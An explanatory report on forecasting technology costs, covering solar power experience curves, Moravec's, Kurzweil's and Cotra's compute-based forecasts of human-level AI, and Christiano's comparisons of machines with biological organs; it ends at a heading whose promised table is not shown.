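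The cost of solar electricity is harder to predict than the price of a module. Nagy and colleagues used data from 1977 to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home systems would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. Baumgärtner and Farmer's average across countries for 2022 was 9.7 cents, which is within that range but well above the central forecast. The comparison is rough because the average counts every country equally and isn't specific to home systems. About half of the variation between countries came from differences in how much electricity a panel produces and another quarter from the cost of finance, neither of which a curve for module prices captures.

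Official projections did much worse. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installed solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. They came from nine teams using integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and climate and inform the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, that cut costs by 80%, compared with the 23% implied by the average projection.

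All 2,905 projections missed in the same direction. Modelling teams present them as dependent on particular assumptions, not as predictions. That is a fair defence of any single scenario, but it doesn't explain the shared error. Way and colleagues point to the limits that modellers add. Many of the models use experience curves, but without limits they would project implausibly fast construction of solar farms. Modellers therefore cap the speed of construction or set a minimum cost, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below those minimums. The International Energy Agency's cost projections were also consistently too high, even in its scenarios with the strongest climate policies.

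Individual experts were also too cautious. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies with forecasts from four statistical methods based on time or production. The statistical ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges. The statistical methods' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, the institute of one of the researchers.

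Both approaches still predicted costs that were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, which would have sped up cost declines in several technologies at once. The results for these six related technologies, over at most ten years, are therefore closer to one test than to six independent tests. In Farmer and Lafond's much broader sample, costs at the longest horizons fell slightly more slowly than the trend predicted, so there is no general reason to expect trend forecasts to be too high.

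Experts may have known that costs could fall quickly but been reluctant to forecast it. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting that costs will drop 80% in ten years, as those of solar systems did in the 2010s. Experts are also often overconfident. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that the true value too often falls outside the range they give.

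Experts are still useful for new technologies that have no production record to extrapolate. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* recommends asking them how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising, then estimating its rate of improvement from past technologies that were similar in both respects. When Sievert and colleagues checked this approach on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs.

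### Cheap modules and expensive installation

By 2023, modules often made up less than half the cost of a solar farm. Baumgärtner and Farmer put modules at about $260 a kilowatt and everything else, including other equipment, installation and permits, at $300 to $900. If the other costs are $600, halving module prices cuts the total by only 15%.

Solar power kept getting cheaper because the cost of modules and the other costs have each fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen in almost three decades of data. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that this is because turbines kept getting bigger and harder to install, while solar panels stayed about the same size. They expect wind power to cost about $43 a megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off near $35, however cheap turbines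 become. The cost of robot labour would level off in the same way if robot parts became cheaper but human supervision did not.

The central forecast for solar in 2050 is about $8 a megawatt-hour, or 0.8 cents a kilowatt-hour, if costs keep falling at the same yearly rate. The experience curve gives the same figure if deployment keeps growing at its current pace. But at that pace solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth must slow before then. Under more plausible deployment, the experience curve gives $12 to $15 a megawatt-hour.

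The amount of solar power the world will build is itself very uncertain, so a cost forecast that leaves this out will look more precise than it is. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) forecast a 90% chance that solar will supply between 18,000 and 290,000 terawatt-hours in 2050. The top of this range is 16 times the bottom, or four doublings. If total module production varied by the same proportion, modules would cost about a third as much at the top as at the bottom.

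Official projections have improved, but many are still high. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 integrated assessment models. In 85% of the scenarios, solar cost more in 2040 than in their central forecast for the same amount of deployment. Most of the gap came from outdated starting costs, and correcting these brought most scenarios into line with the forecast. pv magazine's *US studies show 2050 cost forecasts for solar, wind and batteries* describes research with a similar finding. About half of the projections for 2050 were no lower than the 2023 cost of solar systems, which was roughly $500 a kilowatt.

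### Objections to extrapolating costs

**Researchers mostly study technologies that succeeded.** Nagy and colleagues used whatever records they could find, and people are more likely to keep and publish records of products that do well. Farmer and Lafond then removed 13 technologies that were not clearly improving, including nuclear power, crude oil and petrol. According to Way and colleagues, the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after adjusting for inflation.

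Farmer and Lafond can reply that they only wanted to know whether an established fall in cost continues, and that their sample includes technologies whose trends changed abruptly. This is mostly convincing, but they checked for improvement over each technology's whole record. A technology that improved for several years and then stalled could have failed the check and been excluded, even though a forecaster in its early years would have extrapolated the improvement. The true forecast errors are therefore probably larger than the ones they measured. Their results are also of little use for predicting the cost of a machine that has yet to show a sustained fall in cost.

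**Costs cannot fall for ever.** Way and colleagues reply that they know of no empirical evidence for the cost floors modellers have assumed. Solar's record supports them over periods of a decade or two, but over centuries the objection is decisive. If modules that cost 26 cents a watt became 9.5% cheaper every year for 270 years, a trillion watts of them would cost about 50 cents. A module cannot cost less than its materials, so the trend has to end long before then, and neither formula can show when.

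**Raw materials have not become steadily cheaper as solar panels have.** Farmer and Lafond report that the prices of oil, coal, gas and more than a hundred minerals have all changed by less than a factor of ten over a century. As manufacturing gets cheaper, materials make up a larger share of the remaining cost. Shortages can also interrupt the trend for years. Nagy and colleagues noted that solar costs had recently risen, partly because of materials, and Quartz reported another increase in early 2021, when polysilicon became much more expensive. The first interruption was temporary, as industry experts had expected, and module prices then fell well below their earlier level. Farmer and Lafond's formula allows for such interruptions as part of its yearly shocks, but it does not allow for a permanent slowdown caused by materials.

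**Forecasters choose the form of the learning curve.** *The structure of technological learning* shows that cost forecasts for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, can differ widely even with the same assumed learning rate. The forecasts depend on whether experience with one design or in one region is assumed to lower costs elsewhere, and on whether each part of the cost has its own curve. A single curve for wind power, for example, would miss the costs that have stopped falling.

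**Production may not cause costs to fall.** Total production and time usually rise together, so an experience curve could fit well even if research or general progress caused the entire fall in costs. Falling costs could also cause production to rise, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation is well established but causation is not, and they cite work that found large improvements in technologies before commercial production began.

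The best evidence that producing more of something lowers its cost comes from the Second World War, when governments ordered huge quantities of equipment because they needed it, not because it had become cheap. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of this period which found that higher demand did lower costs, but that a simple time trend predicted costs about as well as the experience curve. Either method can therefore be used to forecast when costs will reach a certain level on current trends. Buying more machines now would bring that date forward only if production itself lowers costs, and the wartime evidence suggests that it causes at least part of the decline.

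## Forecasts from the price of brain-scale computing

The price of computing has fallen faster than the price of solar panels, and for longer, so forecasters have often extrapolated it. To get a date for human-level machines from the trend, they also need an estimate of how much computing a brain does. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose formula for computing power Nordhaus used, began making such estimates in the 1970s. His dates are for human-level capability, and they are relevant to cost only because he also chose a price for the computer.

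### From the retina to a $1,000 brain

Moravec started with the retina because biologists understood its job well and robot vision programs did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reached a date in four steps:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
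3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.
4. Human-like machines make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which Moravec took to mean a "brain" costing about $1,000.

In 1990, $1,000 bought about 1 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS at the same price takes 26.6 doublings, which would end in 2017 at one doubling a year or in 2030 at one every 18 months. Moravec reported a doubling every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the late 1990s, and he expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

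The third step is the weakest. When the essay came out, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is an unusually thin and specialised tissue. He suggested counting signals in the cortex instead, where about 100 trillion links carrying 100 signals a second make 10^16 events a second, 100 times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that the retina might be either more or less efficient than the rest of the brain. Even a target 100 times higher delays the date by less than seven years if computing prices halve every year, though the delay is almost 17 years if they halve every 2.5 years.

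Moravec also checked the estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction and many other fractions would have seemed just as plausible.

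The $1,000 price was much lower than cost parity required. By Hanson's rule, a computer whose price halves every year must earn about 74% of its purchase price annually. An average private-sector worker in the US now costs about $94,000 for 2,000 hours, so a computer that did the whole job would break even at about $126,000, ignoring electricity and supervision. If prices halve every year, they reach that level seven years before they reach $1,000.

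### How Moravec's dates moved

Moravec changed both the computing requirement and the price in his forecasts over the years. The table combines his essay with two of his other accounts, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) and *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998).

| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 article | 1 trillion | Crash programme costing billions | As early as about 1988 |
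| Later versions of the article | 1 trillion | Multimillion-dollar computer | About 2000 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 trillion | $10,000 personal computer | About 2028 |
| Essay and book, 1998 | 100 trillion | $1,000 personal computer | Hardware before 2030, human-like competence about 2038 |

The earliest date depended on a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. Nobody funded one, so the missed date is poor evidence against the method. Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998 because he began to scale up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. Faster progress in computing offset part of the increase.

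The dates for robots depended less on the calculation. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, expected four generations of general-purpose robot, ending with human-class machines with 3 million MIPS in 2030–2040. That was less than a third of his estimate for a brain at the time. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, raised the figure to 30 million MIPS but kept the same dates. He was assuming a thousandfold improvement every 20 years, so a tenfold increase should have delayed the dates by almost seven years.

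### Kurzweil's version

In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure. He still expected a $1,000 computer to match it by around 2020, earlier than Moravec had forecast. Kurzweil's data on 49 machines showed performance per dollar doubling every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by the time he wrote. He expected the doubling to continue even after transistors stopped shrinking around 2019.

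Kurzweil considered processing power necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence. He expected researchers to learn how to program intelligence largely by scanning and copying the brain, and to have mostly mastered the software by 2029, when the average personal computer would have the processing power of 1,000 brains. He dated cheap hardware to 2020 and human-level capability to 2029, but neither date is a forecast of when employers would find machines cheaper than workers.

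### When the hardware arrived

Hardware met Moravec's requirements roughly on time or early. In *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010. In 2004, Virginia Tech reached that speed for about $6 million by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers.

Graphics cards later brought this power to ordinary buyers. By Nvidia's specifications, the GTX 1080 Ti, a $699 card from 2017, could do about 11 trillion calculations a second. The RTX 3080, which cost the same in 2020, could do about 30 trillion in standard arithmetic and 119 trillion in the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use. By the more generous second figure, Moravec's 1998 target was within reach of a machine costing around $1,000 in about 2020. Kurzweil's target for the same year was at least 170 times the card's speed, a gap that would take about 18 years to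 close if the price of computing halved every 2.5 years.

Memory lagged far behind. Moravec thought a brain needed 100 million megabytes, about one byte for each connection between neurons. The RTX 3080 had 10,000 megabytes, one ten-thousandth as much. He had expected memory and speed to grow together, as they had for most of the history of computing.

Cheap machines in 2020 did not have human-level abilities. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, ran on much more expensive equipment. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky compares GPT-3 to a person who spends no more than a second of thought on each word. Robots were further behind. Moravec had planned for multipurpose "universal" robots by 2010, but the most versatile robots in homes were still vacuum cleaners. He had already admitted in 1998 that the household robots he predicted ten years earlier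 had not appeared.

### From running a brain to training one

Ajeya Cotra's report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, explains much of the delay between cheap hardware and capable machines. Moravec priced the computer needed to run a human-level system. Modern AI systems must first learn their skills from enormous numbers of examples, and this training takes far more computing than running the finished system for a year. Cotra therefore asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", a system that would change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on economic impact rather than on cost parity with human labour.

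Moravec expected large factory computers to do the learning for robots and copy the results into cheaper machines. But he also thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when people were plentiful. That reasoning overlooked how valuable a trained system could be if its owner could copy it.

Cotra's main estimates of the computing needed for training follow a simple formula:

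> training computation = calculations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra put the brain at about 10^15 calculations a second and multiplied this by ten because machine designs might be less efficient. Training a system of that size would take about 10^13 examples. If each example takes one second, the total is 10^16 × 1 × 10^13, or 10^29 calculations. Her distribution was centred slightly higher, at about 10^30. If each task took a full day to provide feedback, this would rise to about 10^35. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 calculations.

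Cotra spread her estimate over several possibilities because nobody knew how long the examples would have to be. She gave 20% of the weight to short examples (up to about 17 minutes), 30% to medium ones (up to 12 days), and 15% to longer ones. She gave another 10% to an estimate based on the information in the human genome, 5% to the computation a brain does while growing up (about 10^24 calculations), and 10% to all the computation done by animal brains during evolution (about 10^41). The last 10% covered the chance that none of these would be enough.

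Three trends then determine when someone can afford the training run:

- **Hardware price.** The cost of a calculation halves about every 2.5 years.
- **Algorithmic efficiency.** Better methods halve the number of calculations needed every two to three and a half years.
- **Willingness to spend.** The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending then doubles about every two years until it approaches a limit of about 1% of the largest economy's output.

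In Karnofsky's summary, training a system ten times the size of a human brain on tasks lasting days to months would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021. If a developer could eventually spend $1 trillion, the cost would have to fall by a factor of a million, or 20 halvings. If hardware prices and the number of calculations needed each halve every 2.5 years, the total cost halves every 15 months and reaches $1 trillion in 25 years, around 2046.

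Cotra's full calculation gave 2052 as the median year when training would become affordable, which she rounded to 2050 for transformative AI. She considered 2040 the earliest plausible median and 2080 the latest. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

Although the report does not forecast cost parity, its numbers imply that running such a system would be cheap. Cotra estimated in 2022 that a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10^18 calculations in 2025. At 10^16 calculations a second, an hour of work would cost about $9.50, a fifth of the cost of an average American worker. The hourly cost of training would be low if enough copies shared it. A $1 trillion run spread over 10 million copies, each working 2,000 hours a year for five years, would add $10 an hour. On these assumptions, machines would become cheaper than people at cognitive work almost as soon as anyone could train them, though physical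 work would still need bodies.

### Where superforecasters disagreed

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) answered questions about several of the same inputs. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) used the median answers of about 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) in Cotra's model. The last column of the table gives later estimates, mostly converted from annual growth rates in *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 revision of a related model.

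| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 0.7 × 10^18 in 2024 | Above both by 2023 |
| Hardware price halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.5–2.3 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | About $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | About 9 months |
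| Calculations needed halve every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 7.5 months |
| Median for transformative AI | 2050, later 2040 | About 2090 | |

The superforecasters' inputs moved the median to about 2090, and the largest single reason was their lower forecast of spending. Their figures imply that the most expensive training run in 2050 would cost about $300 million, an amount OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed by 2025. Many of them had estimated current costs and added a modest multiple, while Cotra had based her forecast on what companies could afford if the system was valuable enough. Her figure of $1 billion was too high for GPT-4.5 but much closer than theirs.

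Some of the differences between the forecasts come from the questions. The tournament asked for the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. It also asked about efficiency at classifying images, which Cotra considered an easier problem than training transformative AI. Neither of these explains why the spending forecasts differ.

The superforecasters did not accept Cotra's model, which gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with their inputs. Their direct forecasts were lower. They gave a 3.75% chance of growth of more than 15% in a year and a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, which the tournament defined as either cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation. That definition is closer to cost parity than Cotra's. But their answers were not very stable. Only 26% thought AGI by 2070 was at least as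 likely as not, while 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

### The inputs in 2026

Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She then lengthened the halving time because she expected slower progress on a harder, less measurable goal. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where researchers still have more to discover. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on this input than on any other.

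Recent estimates of algorithmic progress agree fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three, with halving times of six, seven and a half and eight months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* likewise finds that better training techniques and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. Hardware supply is still growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

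Astral Codex Ten puts growth in effective computation, which combines hardware, spending and algorithms, at 10.7 times a year, compared with the 3.6 times that Cotra expected. A trillionfold increase would take about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. A tenfold error in the estimate for the brain moves the date by less than two years at either rate. The growth rates therefore mattered more than the biological estimates, on which Cotra's critics spent much of their effort.

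With updated numbers, researcher Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model forecasts AI capable of automating the whole economy by about 2030, instead of about 2040. In *Takeoff speeds update*, faster growth rates alone move the date only to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from an assumption that AI systems in 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure that is hard to check. The revised forecast also allows for a slowdown, because keeping up the recent pace after about 2030 would require leading AI companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars each on data centres.

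The corrected model agrees with current expectations, which is encouraging, but this isn't yet a successful forecast because the corrections used data that Cotra didn't have and 2030 has not arrived. Evidence from 2026 has mostly pointed towards earlier dates. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that her software engineering forecasts from that January already looked much too conservative. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code, so it concerns one occupation at a few companies.

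### Brain emulation

A brain emulation would be a computer model that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and behave as they do. In principle, its builders would need to scan a brain in enough detail, know how its parts behave and have enough computing power to simulate them, but they would not need to understand intelligence.

Kurzweil expected researchers to be able to map and recreate the relevant features of the brain by the third decade of this century (2021–2030). Sandberg has estimated a range of dates using a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for uncertain inputs, such as the detail required and the pace of progress in hardware and neuroscience, and records when all the requirements are met. This handles uncertainty better than a single trend does, but the result still depends on guesses about how much detail is needed.

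Emulation probably needs more computing than Moravec's estimate for the brain. His figure works out at about 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he considered too few to simulate a real neuron. If an emulation needed 10^18 calculations a second, running it for an hour would cost about $950 at Cotra's price for 2025, roughly 20 times the hourly cost of an average American worker. Closing that gap would take about 11 years if the price of computing halved every 2.5 years, once the scanning and neuroscience were ready.

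Hanson argues that cheap emulations would undercut human wages, because an employer could copy the best worker in a field as often as needed. This argument does not include a date for when emulations will become cheap.

### Does software follow cheap hardware?

All these forecasts assume that people will work out the software reasonably soon after the hardware becomes affordable. Moravec's best evidence for this was the history of his own field, AI. From 1960 to 1990 computers became much cheaper, but AI researchers bought smaller machines, so the power available to each program stayed at about 1 MIPS and progress was slow. After 1990 that power doubled every year, and programs began to recognise speech and drive cars on motorways.

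Hanson questioned this in a published exchange with Moravec. The examples came from chess, vision and speech, which many researchers had avoided because they knew those problems needed fast computers. Other researchers thought their problems were limited by how much a program knew, and faster machines would not necessarily help with those. The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch added that Japan's "fifth generation" project had pursued fast logical inference and achieved little.

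Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers have ordinary workstations and computing prices halve every year. They reach human-level AI in year 20, when a workstation becomes powerful enough. Ten researchers with the same total budget could buy enough power by year 14, but Moravec doubted they could do all the necessary trial and error in time. Hanson pointed out that the model did not specify how many trials were needed or what each would cost, so it cannot show that hardware is the limit.

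Progress since 2020 supports Moravec's view that computing power is important. Much of that progress came from larger training runs. According to Astral Codex Ten, by February 2026 AI systems were completing tasks that take people hours and were close to completing tasks that take a day. But the original assumption was too simple. Although a graphics card with roughly the processing power Moravec wanted was on sale in 2020, developers still had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training to make systems much more useful.

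A fixed target based on the brain also becomes outdated as software improves. If efficiency triples every year, a task needs about 59,000 times less computation after ten years, while the estimate of what the brain does stays the same. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related objection by comparing energy use. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive when computers could draw 20 watts. Machines may differ from brains as much in how they use computation as in how they use energy. These are good reasons not to treat brain estimates as precise requirements, but the estimates can still be useful as rough guides, since Cotra's model gives a much more reasonable date once its growth rates are corrected.

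Karnofsky argues that a system also needs a way to practise the task a huge number of times. Developers can give a language model billions of sentences or have it write and test computer programs automatically. A robot learning to repair plumbing needs either a good simulation or many hours with real pipes. Moravec expected machines to master movement and hand-eye coordination after chess and theorem proving. Cheap computing could therefore make machines cheaper than people for much office work years before it does so for physical work.

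## Machine parts compared with organs: energy and manufacturing cost

Other organs besides the brain have man-made counterparts. Dialysis machines do part of the work of kidneys, cameras do the work of eyes, and solar panels collect energy from sunlight as leaves do. If engineers fall short of evolution by a similar factor in each case, forecasters could use that factor to estimate how much other machines must improve to match biology.

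The AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to measure this shortfall in informal notes. He concluded that man-made devices typically need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as their biological counterparts for the same performance. Manufacturing costs differ by a further factor of roughly 100 to 10,000. The gap was smaller and more consistent than he had expected.

The notes are unsigned and undated. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* credits their summary table to Christiano, but according to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, Cotra credits it to Danny Hernandez, who drew on Christiano's research. Christiano probably wrote the notes in 2018 or soon after, since they cite an article from August 2018 and Cotra's report appeared in 2020.

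### Turning prices into energy

Christiano compared a kidney with a machine using energy as the common unit. For an organ, he counted the food energy in its tissue, about 1.5 kilocalories per gram for a liver. Building the tissue from raw ingredients adds perhaps 15–30%. For a machine, he converted its price to energy at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), roughly what energy costs.

A dialysis machine that costs $15,000 and serves 15 patients comes to $1,000 per patient, or 20,000 kWh. A kidney weighs about 150 grams and contains about 0.2 kWh. The machine therefore takes about 100,000 times as much energy per patient to make. Christiano thought the gap was closer to 10,000 times, because the dialysis industry has a reputation for inefficiency and part of the price pays for patents and licences.

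This method includes wages, research and profit in a machine's price, but only energy in a body's cost. Christiano acknowledged that energy is usually a minority of what manufacturers spend, and thought the conversion might exaggerate evolution's advantage by up to a factor of ten. The method may also err in the other direction, though by less. Predators recover only about 10% of the energy their prey consumed, so tissue may take several times more energy to produce than it contains.

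### Kidneys, hearts, leaves, eyes and brains

The table gives each gap in orders of magnitude, so 3 means the machine needs 1,000 times as much energy as the organ. The revised columns correct some of Christiano's figures and update others.

| Machine and organ | Running, Christiano | Running, revised | Making, Christiano | Making, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine, kidneys | 2–3 | 1.4 | 4–5 | no new figure |
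| Artificial heart, heart | 1–2 | under 1 | no figure | no figure |
| Solar panel, leaf | panel slightly better | no new figure | about 6 | about 5 |
| Camera, eye | about 3 | no new figure | about 6 | about 5 |
| AI chip, brain | 1–2 | about 1 | about 5 | about 4 |

The largest correction to a running cost is for kidneys. A dialysis machine draws 2–3 kilowatts for about 10 hours a week, or about 170 watts averaged over the week. Christiano guessed that kidneys use 0.5 watts, based on their share of body mass (about 0.5%). But *Scaling of organ masses in mammals and birds* puts human kidneys at 0.4% of body mass and 8.2% of resting energy use, or about 6.6 watts in a body that uses 80. *Learning from the kidney* gives a rate of 440 kilocalories per kilogram a day, which is almost the same. The machine uses about 26 times as much energy as the kidneys, instead of about 340 times.

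Christiano's figure of 2.5 watts for the heart needs a similar correction. The heart accounts for 8.7% of resting energy use, or about 7 watts. He thought an artificial heart draws much less than 50 watts, which would be less than seven times what a biological heart uses. A pump that drives artificial ventricles weighs about 6 kilograms, compared with about 0.3 kilograms for a heart.

Solar panels convert sunlight slightly more efficiently than leaves do, but they cost far more to build. At the 2018 price of about $1 a watt, a panel needed about 4,000 days to produce energy worth its own price. That is about 8,000 times as long as the fastest-growing water plants take to double, which is about half a day. At the 2023 module price of 26 cents a watt, the payback time falls to about 1,000 days, or about 2,000 times the plants' doubling time.

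Christiano also directly compared the cost of making panels and leaves, and got a gap of about 4 million times. This was partly a mistake, because he gave ten square metres of rice leaves a mass of 40 grams, while his own figure of 20–50 grams per square metre gives 200–500 grams. With that correction and the 2023 module price, the gap is roughly 90,000 to 220,000 times. He had little confidence in his original calculation, because it implied that a plant could capture as much energy as was used to build it in about a minute, and no plant grows nearly that fast.

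Christiano compared the eye mainly with a camera sensor from 2003. The sensor needed ten times as much power as an eye and had a tenth of the resolution in time and a hundredth of the precision. Multiplying these gives the eye a 10,000-fold advantage. He reduced this to about 1,000-fold because the measurements showed the eye at its best, for example at the centre of the visual field, where vision is sharpest.

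The gap in manufacturing energy between the camera and the eye is also smaller than he calculated. A $15 phone camera converts to 300 kWh at his rate, but he wrote 600. He then multiplied by ten because the camera had fewer pixels than an eye has receptors. Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024), in *Why animals can outrun robots*, find that the latest smartphone cameras have about as many pixels as a human eye has rods and cones. If such a camera still costs about $15, making it takes about 50,000 times as much energy as making an eye.

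### The chip and the brain in 2026

Christiano compared the brain with Nvidia's V100, a chip that did about 50 trillion calculations a second on 300 watts. He assumed that a brain does 1,000 trillion (10^15) a second on 20 watts, which would make it 300 times as energy-efficient as the chip. He then lowered that figure to about 30, partly because the V100 used more precise arithmetic than a brain probably needs and partly because 10^15 was at the top of his range for the brain. Joseph Carlsmith, who investigated for Open Philanthropy how much computation it takes to match the brain's abilities, thinks 10^15 calculations a second is more likely than not to be enough.

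Nvidia's newer B200 does about 4,500 trillion less precise, 8-bit operations a second, according to *NVIDIA B200 benchmarks are out. The inference economics just changed again*. It draws up to about 1,000 watts. The brain is therefore about 11 times as energy-efficient as the chip if the brain does 10^15 calculations a second, and about as efficient if it does 10^14, the bottom of Christiano's range.

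Manufacturing costs have fallen too. Christiano guessed that a V100 cost $3,000 to make. Matching a brain took 20 of them, or $60,000, which converts to 1.2 million kWh. A brain contains about 2 kWh, so the gap was a factor of about 600,000, which he rounded down to 100,000 because he thought the method exaggerated it. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* implies a cost of about $1,400 for a brain's worth of computing and a gap of about 14,000. Without Christiano's rounding, the gap has shrunk by 1.6 orders of magnitude in about eight years. That matches his estimate of one order of magnitude every five years, though at least 0.3 of the 1.6 comes from the switch to less precise arithmetic.

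The gap for the B200 also depends heavily on which price is used. Epoch AI estimates a gross margin of about 80%, so the chip sells for about five times what it costs to make. Epoch AI's manufacturing cost excludes research, software and Nvidia's profit. Using the selling price would put the gap at about 70,000.

### How reliable the comparison is

Christiano's summary table does not always match his calculations. The table puts the chip's manufacturing gap at four orders of magnitude, but he settles on five in the text. For storing energy, he compares a plant that turns electricity into liquefied gas with a liver, which turns sugar into fat. He calculates a gap of three orders of magnitude in the text, but the table lists two. The table also lists solar panels as ten times as efficient as photosynthesis, while in the text he calls them a little more efficient.

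Astral Codex Ten objects that the estimates span five orders of magnitude and change over time. Solar panels used to be much further behind plants, and in a few decades they may be ahead. This is a good reason not to use a single "nature's advantage" figure for every technology. The corrections above strengthen the objection, since simple changes to the inputs move several of the gaps by a factor of ten.

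The choice of examples also affects the result. Christiano chose mainly organs that engineers have tried to copy, and artificial organs have to work with a living body. Comparing arithmetic, or the cargo that birds and aeroplanes can carry, would have favoured machines. On the other hand, he left out organs such as the liver as a whole, because researchers don't understand many of its functions well enough to copy them.

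A larger sample would help. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* lists more than 30 problems that have both evolved and engineered solutions, including flying, insulation and producing light. The project would measure how long engineers took to reach half of nature's performance, match it and then double it, but it has not published any results.

### Motors, batteries and whole animals

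Christiano's table has machines using 100 times as much energy as animals to move, but he shows no calculation. Burden and colleagues report that Ranger, a walking robot that covered 65 kilometres on one battery charge, used half as much energy as a human walker for the same weight and distance. However, Ranger walked on a smooth track, and a small rock could have tripped it.

Burden and colleagues compare the parts of running robots and animals more systematically. Their main findings for robots heavier than 1 kilogram are:

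- **Energy storage.** Fat stores about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as batteries. It also stores more than twice as much as an engine's fuel, because cells convert about 70% of the energy in fat while engines convert about 25%.
- **Power and torque.** Electric motors deliver at least ten times as much power per kilogram as muscle at their peak. Muscle produces two to five times as much torque per kilogram as a motor without gears, but suitable gearing closes this gap.
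- **Efficiency.** Motors can turn more than 90% of their energy into movement, while muscle fibres in most animals manage about 30%.
- **Frames.** Carbon fibre is three to five times as stiff as bone for its weight and about ten times as strong.

Apart from energy storage, these parts are mostly as good as biological ones or better, yet animals still run faster, further and over rougher ground than robots. Burden and colleagues conclude that the main problem is combining the parts. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) still finds robots' top speeds well below those of animals. A forecast based on the price or efficiency of separate components would leave out the difficulty of combining them.

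### Dates for closing the manufacturing gaps

If a machine is five orders of magnitude behind and gains one every five years, it catches up in 25 years. The table applies the same calculation to other manufacturing gaps, starting from 2026. It illustrates the arithmetic and is not a published forecast.

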